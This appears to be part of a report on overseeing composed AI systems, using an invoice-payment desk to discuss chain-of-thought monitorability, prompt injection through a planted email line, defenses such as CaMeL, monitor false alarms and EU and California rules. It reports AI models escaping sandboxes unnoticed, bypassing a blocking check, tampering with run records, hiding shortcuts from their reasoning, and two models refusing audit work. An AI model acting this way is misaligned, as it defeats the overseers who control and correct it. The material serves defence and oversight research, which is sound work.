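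The controller in a composed system is easy to retarget if it runs an explicit search, because its goal is then a scoring rule in a file that the firm can rewrite. But the large model may also contain a search, and only someone with access to its activations could look for it. The two proposals therefore require the most from the company that hosts the large model, even though the controller has formal authority over the action.

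### Production language models

Researchers can recover some of the reasoning inside a commercial model, but slowly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reproduce the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku using about 30 million features, patterns of activity that often match a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features had influenced which others, and test the graph by suppressing or swapping features in Haiku itself.

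When researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it activated features for possible final words before it began the second line, so it had planned the ending without writing the plan down.

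The results also show that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one set of features to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

The method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even a short prompt took a few hours of work, so it is unsuitable for checking every invoice. A developer that had kept the exact input to each call could use it to investigate a few serious incidents.

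With other methods, researchers can answer a single question about a model without explaining its whole computation. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal representations that the model used to recognise a test, and in some cases it then misbehaved more often. This kind of check matters when a model might be doing well because it recognises that it is being tested. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that, for routine oversight of frontier models, other methods cannot yet fully replace reading what a model writes as it works.

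### Written reasoning as evidence

Written reasoning takes much less work to check than activations, because a person or another language model can read it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning has been one of the most useful kinds of evidence.

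*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why reading a model's chain of thought might be a reliable way to monitor it. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before it writes something. Longer reasoning has to pass through the text. The most serious harms need complicated plans, so a model would probably have to write down part of such a plan to carry it out. OpenAI also reported at one point that its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor.

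By December 2026 this argument was weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. They measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best model AISI had tested, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

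*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result with a wider set of tasks. It estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks of a length that takes a person between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly every task in the test. The same researchers had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

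AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. These results show what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures for how often they do it in normal use.

A third experiment told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes runs in which Mythos refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of its runs across the experiment. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16 per cent of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape. AISI used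 a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

This experiment matters for written reasoning because many overseers would rely on actions instead if the text became less informative. Written reasoning and actions both seem to be getting weaker as evidence at the same time.

### Why the text is becoming less informative

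OpenAI researchers studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). As proxies for monitorability, they measured what a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models could do more without written reasoning as base models got better at predicting text, and with some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

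If they are right, the loss is partly a side effect of making models more capable, and developers cannot avoid it just by leaving the reasoning out of the reward. The measure of control needs care because different kinds of control can give different results. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relation between how well a model controlled its reasoning and how well a monitor could use that reasoning depended on the kind of control and on what the monitor was trying to predict.

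Developers can also damage the evidence by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the run from the reasoning alone would have thought the model had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

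Developers who add safety to a controller's reward could make the same mistake. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, the judge scores an agent's safety from both its reasoning and its tool calls. An agent could learn from such a judge to stop writing down unsafe thoughts while still acting on some of them. Showing the judge only the tool calls would reduce this risk but not remove it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways reasoning can lose its value as evidence. One is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the rewarded output, so training on the output also changes the reasoning. This applies to the Conductor, which reasons in writing before it produces each plan.

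*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about the steps a model took from questions about what influenced it. For example, a large model might need to write out a long comparison of invoices to solve a problem, but not need to mention that a line planted by a fraudster affected its judgment. A monitor reading that reasoning could then miss the fraudster's influence.

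*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The last is that the monitor catches the harm. When several warning signs appear together, the paper advises looking for the earliest condition that failed. A better monitor will not help if the relevant reasoning is missing from the text.

Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents had tried to alter the records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work, but their reasoning in those cases was still transparent. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. But the technology news site The Stack noted that OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.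 Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that monitoring the reasoning "has no good substitute now".

Models also react to being watched. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they had information that a monitor was present. A firm that tells the controller it is being monitored may therefore get a less informative log.

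### The controller's log

A small controller may be easier to monitor through its written reasoning than the large model it calls. Wang, Low and colleagues link reasoning without text to how well a base model predicts text, and small models generally predict text less well. A controller with 8 billion parameters should therefore need to write down more of its steps. This is an inference, because their study was not about controllers. Most trained controllers also go through reinforcement learning, which can increase a model's control over what it writes.

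The larger problem is that the controller's reasoning may not contain the decision. At the invoice desk, the reasoning might read, "The account looks different, so I will ask the large model," followed by the large model's reply and a payment. Even if that reasoning were accurate, the firm would still not know why the large model approved the payment.

The provider determines how much of that call the firm can see. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the options in May 2026 and found that OpenAI gave callers a summary of a model's reasoning and a count of the tokens it used, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary for some models, but left it out by default for its Fable and Mythos models. A summary is weaker evidence because another model has filtered the reasoning.

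We can also infer less than we used to from a short or empty reasoning record. If a large model can, without writing anything, do mathematics that would take a strong student 40 minutes, it may have weighed several considerations about the supplier before writing its first word. A low token count is therefore poor evidence that the model only compared two account numbers.

The firm can measure how much each part of its log helps predict the controller's decisions by adapting the method that Chung and colleagues used for Sokoban. It would train a predictor to predict whether the controller will pay an invoice, giving it more of the log each time. The figures below are invented for a test with equal numbers of paid and held invoices, where random guessing would be right half the time.

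| What the predictor sees | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The invoice and the supplier's records | 71% |
| The same, plus the controller's reasoning before the call | 74% |
| The same, plus the large model's reply | 96% |

Here the controller's reasoning adds 3 points and the large model's reply adds 22. A firm with these results should not rely on reading the controller's reasoning to catch a bad payment, because most of what determines the payment appears only after the call. If the reasoning had added 20 points instead, reading it would catch many bad payments early with little effort. Information that appears in both places counts toward whichever comes first, so the order affects these figures.

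The test can show that a decision depends on the call, but it doesn't explain the reply. The firm could get more of the reasoning into its own log by having the controller ask narrower questions, such as which account number appears on each invoice and whether they all match. A simple program can check each answer. This approach requires more calls and might miss signs of fraud that the large model would notice if it saw everything together. The controller could also ask follow-up questions about a doubtful reply, since OpenAI researchers have found that a monitor does better when it can read a model's reasoning about such questions. That helps the firm only if the provider returns the reasoning.

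A firm could avoid the provider's limits by running an open-weight large model, whose parameters anyone can download. It could read the full reasoning, train probes on the activations and test whether changing the activations changes the advice. The firm would need much more computing power and staff who know how to do this, and might have to accept a less capable adviser. Alternatively, the provider could run the probes and return a warning with each reply, without revealing the activations. The firm would have to trust the provider's probes, unless it could test them on invoices whose faults it already knew.

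## Permissions and monitoring at the point of action

A firm may never learn why a hosted large model approved a payment, but the payment goes through only when the firm's own software carries out a tool call. At that step, the firm can limit what the call does, whichever model proposed it. It can also record the calls and investigate any that look wrong.

### Limits on what a payment call can do

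Security engineers try to give each part of a system only the permissions its job requires, a principle called least privilege. The controller at the invoice desk has to pay suppliers, but it doesn't need to choose the bank account. The firm can therefore build a payment tool whose only input is a purchase order number. Ordinary code then takes the amount from the order and the account from the firm's register of suppliers. A fraudster might convince the controller that the paper supplier has changed banks, but the controller would have nowhere to enter the new account. The controller should also have no permission to edit the register, since changing an account there could redirect a payment.

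A spending limit caps the loss from calls that the firm allows. Suppose the tool refuses any payment above €5,000 and pays out no more than €40,000 a day. The most the firm can lose is €40,000 a day, or €120,000 if nobody notices for three days. This holds even for mistakes that nobody foresaw. But the limit has to be high enough for the busiest days, and the tool will still pay bad invoices that fall within it.

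The firm can also make actions easier to reverse. A bank transfer is hard to recover, so the tool can hold each payment in a queue until four o'clock and let a clerk cancel it before then. Emails can wait as drafts in the same way.

For some actions, the firm may want a person's approval first. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) called human approval the best defense then available but expected it to work badly, because "users will learn to click 'OK' to everything". If the desk handles 300 invoices a day and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes ten hours. A clerk with less time will stop reading them. Willison was also nervous about software that learns which actions are low-risk and approves those automatically, because attackers look for the cases it misjudges. A fixed rule leaves them fewer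 misjudgments to exploit. The firm could require approval only for the first payment to a new account, which might come up a few times a week.

### Instructions planted in an email

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into material that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user. The attack can work because a language model receives the user's request and the outside material together as text and may not distinguish between them.

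Suppose the paper supplier's €4,800 invoice arrives by email, and a fraudster has added a line telling any AI system handling it that the supplier has a new bank account, that the finance director has approved the change and that the payment is urgent. The fraudster lacks access to the firm's payment tool, which the controller can use. Security researchers call a program like the controller a confused deputy when someone with fewer permissions tricks it into misusing its own.

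An attacker who wants data instead of money could plant a line telling the controller to collect every supplier's bank details and send them to an outside address. Willison points out that an agent can also leak data without sending a message, by displaying an image whose web address contains the stolen text. The attacker's server receives the text as part of the request for the image. Running the agent in a sandbox with few network connections helps, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still get the agent to send the data out in a plausible message.

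Willison wrote in 2023 that people had already tried the obvious defenses against prompt injection, such as warnings in the prompt, special marks around outside text and AI detectors, and found them inadequate. He proposed designing the system so that a successful injection could do little damage.

### One model to plan and another to read

Willison's design uses two language models. The privileged model receives requests from the user and can call tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them. Willison calls this software the controller, but it serves as a scaffold.

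Suppose a clerk asks the system to pay the paper supplier's latest invoice. The privileged model requests the invoice email. The scaffold fetches it, stores it under the name $EMAIL, and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model requests the account number and the amount in $EMAIL. The scaffold puts the real email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answers as $ACCOUNT and $AMOUNT. Finally, the privileged model requests a payment of $AMOUNT to $ACCOUNT, and the scaffold fills in the values and pays.

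The fraudster's line reaches only the quarantined model, so it cannot add a second payment or start collecting other suppliers' details. But it can make the quarantined model return the fraudster's account number. The money then goes to the fraudster, even though the privileged model chose the right sequence of tool calls.

Willison allows the quarantined model's answer to pass directly to the privileged model only when the answer must come from a fixed set of categories. The scaffold can check that the answer is in the set, and a category name cannot contain a further instruction.

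The advice arrangement already has part of this design, because the large model reads the invoice and has no tools. However, the controller normally reads the invoice too, along with the large model's reply, which could repeat the planted line. To separate the controller from the invoice properly, the firm would have to keep the email out of the controller's prompt and let the scaffold pass on only "match", "mismatch" or "unclear". The fraudster could still turn a "mismatch" into a "match", so the payment tool should still take the account from the register. With only these three replies, the controller would also lose useful advice, such as the suggestion to phone the supplier.

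Willison himself called the design "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. A single mistake that lets outside text through to the privileged model would undo the protection. The design also assumes that everything the user types is trustworthy, so if a clerk copies the supplier's email into the request, the planted line arrives as part of the user's instructions.

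### How CaMeL follows each value

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, to address the problem of the wrong account number. It keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it.

The privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. A plan for the paper supplier's invoice might be:

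```
email = get_email("latest invoice, paper supplier")
account = ask_reader("Which account does it name?", email)
amount = ask_reader("How much does it ask for?", email)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The program sends text to the quarantined model through a function, here called ask_reader. The interpreter attaches two tags to each result, one for its sources and one for the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a short Python rule that inspects the tool's inputs and their tags, and either allows the call or denies it with a reason.

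Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a payment tool with a rule that neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. Under that rule, the interpreter would block the last line of the plan because any account number taken from an email is untrusted. It would not have to detect the planted instruction or assess whether the new account looked suspicious.

The same rule would also refuse an honest invoice, since the email supplies the amount as well. The firm could solve this by taking both inputs from its own records.

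| Value | Source | Can the payment tool use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account named in the email | quarantined model, from the email | no |
| Amount named in the email | quarantined model, from the email | no |
| Supplier's account | the firm's register | yes |
| Amount of the order | the firm's purchase order | yes |

A better plan would look up the last two values, compare the invoice with the order, and pay the order amount if they match. The email could then affect whether the firm pays, but not whom or how much. A fraudster who made a false invoice match a real order could at worst cause the firm to pay its genuine supplier too early.

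The tag for permitted readers protects against leaks. The firm could allow only its own staff and the paper supplier to read that supplier's invoices, and the interpreter would then block any email sending the invoices to anyone else, even if the sandbox permits email. The same tag could keep the invoices from being sent to an outside provider's large model. ToolOrchestra's preference weights could only make the controller less likely to call that model, whereas a rule in the interpreter would block any call containing the invoices.

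### What the rules cost

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks for AI assistants. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans. These runs contained no attacks, so they measure how much the defense interferes with ordinary work.

CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks and blocked another 26, all of which were legitimate. It let the plan run in the other 22, but the plan did not do what the user wanted. It completed six of the 16 banking tasks. Some of the blocked tasks probably resembled the honest invoice, in that they needed a value from a source that the rules treated as untrusted.

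Nikolaou and colleagues expect stronger planning models to avoid some of the 22 failures. Writing a complete plan in advance, without seeing the documents, is harder than choosing one step at a time, so a controller with 8 billion parameters might write worse plans than Haiku did. The firm could have the large model write the plan instead, sending it only the clerk's request and no invoices. The interpreter would still apply the rules, so the firm would not need to give the large model direct access to the payment tool.

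The tests used one model and did not include a run without CaMeL, so they do not show how many tasks Haiku would have completed by itself. The firm could have a much lower rate of blocked tasks if it handles the same few kinds of task every day and can adjust its tools and rules to suit them.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL's rules apply to one tool call at a time, so they can enforce a requirement such as "never pay an account taken from an email", but not one that concerns the whole run, such as "a clerk must eventually decide every invoice the system holds". CaMeL also detects a violation only when it reaches the forbidden call, after earlier steps may have used a lot of time and money.

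Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the plan before it runs. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the plan can reach and every step between points. It labels each point with the tools called so far and whether each tool's inputs come from trusted sources. A model checker, software that searches such a map exhaustively, then tests the map against rules written in temporal logic.

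Two rules for the invoice desk could be

AG(*pay new account* → *clerk has phoned*)

AG(*hold invoice* → AF(*clerk decides*)).

A means "on every path through the plan", G means "at every point" and F means "now or at some later point". The first formula requires the phone call to come before any payment to a new account. The second requires a clerk to eventually decide on every held invoice. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns a path that breaks it, and the scaffold prompts the privileged model to repair the plan.

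To test rules of this kind, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a safe plan for an agent that responds to computer security alerts and seven unsafe variations on it. One variation disconnected a computer from the network without the required approval, and another opened an incident ticket and never closed it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one that passed an untrusted network address to a tool. The researchers chose the plans to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result is weak evidence of how often such failures occur. In another test, Haiku wrote the unsafe plans itself in response to requests designed to elicit them, such as one to skip approval because time was short. CaMeLoT caught the four plans the researchers report, and CaMeL caught none.

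Checking a plan in advance cannot replace checking it during the run. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL rules for tools that change something. Most of the other six depended on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can open a shared file. The checker also treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it can reject a safe plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes replacing Python with a purpose-built language that has bounded loops and simple conditions, which would make plans easier to analyse.

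A plan can also follow every security rule and still not do what the user asked, for example if a planted instruction causes an agent to stop early. CaMeLoT can derive additional rules from the user's request. A language model chooses from ten fixed forms, such as "this action must happen" or "only these actions may have side effects", and ordinary code turns the choice into a formula and rejects any formula that mentions a nonexistent tool. These rules are less dependable than rules the firm has written itself, because the language model may misinterpret the request.

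### Harmless steps that add up to harm

People can only write rules against harmful actions they have thought of. Suppose the controller pays every invoice on the day it arrives because that clears the queue fastest. Each payment goes to the right supplier for the right amount, and no rule about accounts, amounts or approvals would stop it, but by the end of the month the firm cannot pay its staff.

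Other sequences get around an existing rule. With a limit of €5,000 per payment, a controller could settle a €12,000 invoice in three parts. The firm can add a limit on the total paid to each supplier, but it has to foresee the problem first.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes cases from the company's internal use of a model that works unsupervised for very long periods. In one, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, and the model got around its sandbox to do so. Earlier models had stopped when they met a barrier. In another case, a check blocked one of the model's actions, and the model reached the same result through steps the check did not recognise. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the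 outcome.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But it gives no rates, and the model did not always repeat its original behavior in the replays. The first version of the monitor also paused sessions more often than necessary, so OpenAI has been adjusting it.

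### Restricting one actor or many

In the advice arrangement, only the controller can call the payment tool, so one set of permissions covers every payment and the firm's own log contains every attempt. The large model's advice may be wrong or hostile, but it can cause only payments that the controller has permission to make.

In a delegation arrangement, the firm has to restrict every large model that can act. In Fugu-Ultra, for example, each model that the controller directs may call tools in the user's environment. If five such models each have a limit of €40,000 a day, the firm could lose €200,000 a day. The limit should instead apply to the payment tool and cover the combined payments of all the models.

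Tracking the source of a value also gets harder. CaMeLoT labels a value computed from several others with the tag of the least trusted one. If one large model reads the email and writes a summary, everything in that summary is untrusted, and so is anything another model writes after reading it. After a few exchanges, almost all the text in the system could be untrusted, and the payment tool would refuse nearly every request. The firm could separate the work by giving one model the emails but no payment tool, and another the payment tool but only the firm's own records. The controller's access lists determine which model sees which earlier results, so the scaffold would have to check those lists too, in case the controller mistakenly gives the second model the first one's results.

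A commercial system may not let customers give different permissions to different models. Tang and colleagues present Fugu to its users as a single model, and Fugu chooses among large models behind that interface. A customer's software can still inspect each tool call that reaches the customer's environment, and limits on the tool itself apply whichever model made the call.

The controller's permission to delegate should also be restricted. If the controller may not pay a new account but can instruct a large model that may, it can get around the restriction by delegating the payment. A simple rule is that a controller cannot delegate an action it is not permitted to take itself. The payment software would enforce this by checking the permissions of both the model that makes the call and the controller that started the task.

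### What developers monitor

Some actions that an agent is permitted to take could still be harmful, so developers use monitors to look for them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI was monitoring the coding agents used by its staff in March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agents' actions and written reasoning, and flagged attempts to bypass security controls or act against the user's intent. Reviews came within 30 minutes, and the system had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts.

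OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the several layers of monitoring the company had by October. Probes first read a model's activations, followed by a reviewing model, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. It wants staff to intervene before an incident gets worse. Layered monitoring can save money if quick, cheap checks cover all the traffic and slower ones examine only what those checks flag.

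The firm with the invoice desk could copy most of this, although it could run activation probes only on its own controller.

OpenAI uses monitoring as one of several safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes for models during research, close monitoring when staff use them, and protections against misuse and misalignment when the public does. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra calls training the model's own conduct the "primary lever" and describes monitoring as a way to see what models are doing. The overview also compares flags from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but fewer flags can also mean that the monitor missed more. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, so the comparison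 would be stronger with a separate estimate of how much the monitor missed for each model.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a system takes a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor detects 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The monitor would then flag about 1,000 harmless actions a day along with about 10 harmful ones.

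| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 998,990 | 998,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

About 1 per cent of the flags are real (9.9 of 1,010). If a person needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing them takes 84 hours a day, the work of ten or eleven people. Because nearly all the flags are harmless, reviewers may start dismissing them without reading them, as a clerk does with approval requests.

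Catching more of the harmful actions would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the monitor caught all 10, only 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.001 per cent.

Adding a second check helps much more. Suppose another monitor examines only the 1,010 flagged actions, keeps 99 per cent of the correct flags and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones. About 9.8 correct flags and 10 false ones remain, which a person can review in under two hours. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, two language models may flag the same harmless action, so more false alarms would probably remain.

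Real monitors can have much higher false-alarm rates. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested language models as auditors on records of AI agents whose misconduct human reviewers had labelled. When the strongest auditors wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the harmless records, they caught nearly all the cases of agents cheating on their tasks and about 80 per cent of the cases of agents deliberately hiding their abilities. Catching more misconduct meant accepting more false alarms. At a 5 per cent rate, a million harmless actions would produce 50,000 false alarms, although these auditors judged whole records, which are far fewer than single actions.

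Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are not yet suitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but that they are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. If *d* is the detection rate, *a* the false-alarm rate and *f* the share of records flagged, the share that really contain misconduct is

*p* = (*f* − *a*)/(*d* − *a*).

If *d* is 80 per cent, *a* is 5 per cent and the auditor flags 8.75 per cent of records, then the estimate is that 5 per cent contain misconduct. This estimate does not require the auditor to be right about any particular record. But the method fails when misconduct is very rare. If one record in 100,000 were bad, the auditor would flag 5.00075 per cent of them, and nobody knows a false-alarm rate precisely enough to distinguish that from the 5 per cent expected with no misconduct.

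A single error rate does not capture all of an auditor's weaknesses. Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to review the records. They cite METR's investigation of a hack by AI agents that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, so METR had to use AI to read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. At the invoice desk, a monitor could likewise accept the controller's explanation that the supplier has changed banks, unless it sees only the payment call and the register.

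False alarms are a much smaller problem for the firm than for a company that runs millions of agents. If the desk makes 200 payments a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces one false alarm a week, and a clerk can investigate each one properly. The firm could even accept a rate of 1 per cent, or two false alarms a day, to catch more fraud.

The monitor also has to act in time. A review that takes up to 30 minutes is fast enough to correct a draft or restore a file, but too slow to stop an instant bank transfer. If the firm holds each payment for an hour, a clerk has at least half an hour after the review to phone the supplier.

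## Rules based on capability and rules based on authority

A law has to specify whose systems it covers. Capability rules cover a model because of what it can do, which lawmakers usually judge from test results or the amount of computing used to train it. Authority rules cover a use, and depend on which actions a system may take, how far it can act without a person, or what duties fall on the organisation that deploys it. For a firm's invoice payment system, a capability rule would mostly bind the company that trained the large model, and an authority rule would mostly bind the firm.

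### Capability rules now in force

The EU AI Act relies on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only indicative, since a model above it does not count if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model can count even if it falls below. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, give companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

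The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts because developers plan their computing in advance. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but it cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, so even this capability rule takes some account of authority.

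These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model, require changes, and restrict or recall it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

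California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

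The laboratories' frameworks base their rules on test results instead of compute. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies. Test results indicate danger more directly than compute, but they also vary with the controller and scaffold.

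### The compute behind a small controller

A standard estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

ToolOrchestra's controller began as the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Its developer, Alibaba, reports that it pre-trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

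6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Line | Operations | Qwen3-8B's compute as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | about 17 times |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | about 17 per cent |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | about 1.7 per cent |

Under the Commission's criterion, the controller's base model is general-purpose but well below the threshold for systemic risk. A model trained on the same data would need about 46 billion parameters to reach that threshold.

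The estimate leaves out the large models that the controller calls. Many of them probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but the Act does not add their training compute to the controller's. It does count work intended to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic data, so the calls a controller makes during its own training might count, though they would make little difference. A large model that uses a trillion parameters for each token performs about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so ten billion tokens of answers would add 2 × 10²² operations, or about 1 per cent of the controller's total.

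### Modified models and systems built on others' models

Most developers make a controller by further training an existing open model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

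A third of Qwen3-8B's training compute is about 5.8 × 10²³ operations. The two graphics processors that trained the similarly sized Conductor would need about nine years to perform that many, even if each ran at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak rate of Nvidia's H100. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

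The test works for a developer who adds knowledge to a model, since that takes a lot of data, but it works poorly for controllers because a little training can change what a composed system does. In Trinity, fewer than 20,000 trained parameters determine which large model handles each turn. A regulator could still use the broader standard of a significant change in capabilities, but would then have to decide whether better use of other companies' models counts as a capability of the controller.

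When a company builds a system on someone else's model, the supplier remains responsible for the model, and the builder takes on whatever duties apply to systems. The firm with the invoice desk would therefore not have to document the frontier model it calls.

The division of duties can shift when both companies are outside the EU. Suppose a US developer supplies a model to a Japanese company, which builds it into a product and sells it there. The US developer is normally the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the Japanese company becomes the provider of a model it did not train and may know little about. A company that directs a large pool of models could acquire a provider's duties for any of them.

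The guidelines classify models one at a time. A system does not cross the 10²⁵ threshold by outperforming the models inside it, however large the gain.

### Authority rules and their delays

The Act's main authority rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, school admissions and credit checks on individuals, whatever the size of the model. Providers must design these systems so that people can override and stop them. Deployers must monitor the systems, assign competent people to oversee them and keep logs for at least six months. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that this year's amendments postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review notes that the amendments left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. At the end of 2026, the EU is therefore enforcing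 its capability rules, but its main authority rules will not apply for at least another year.

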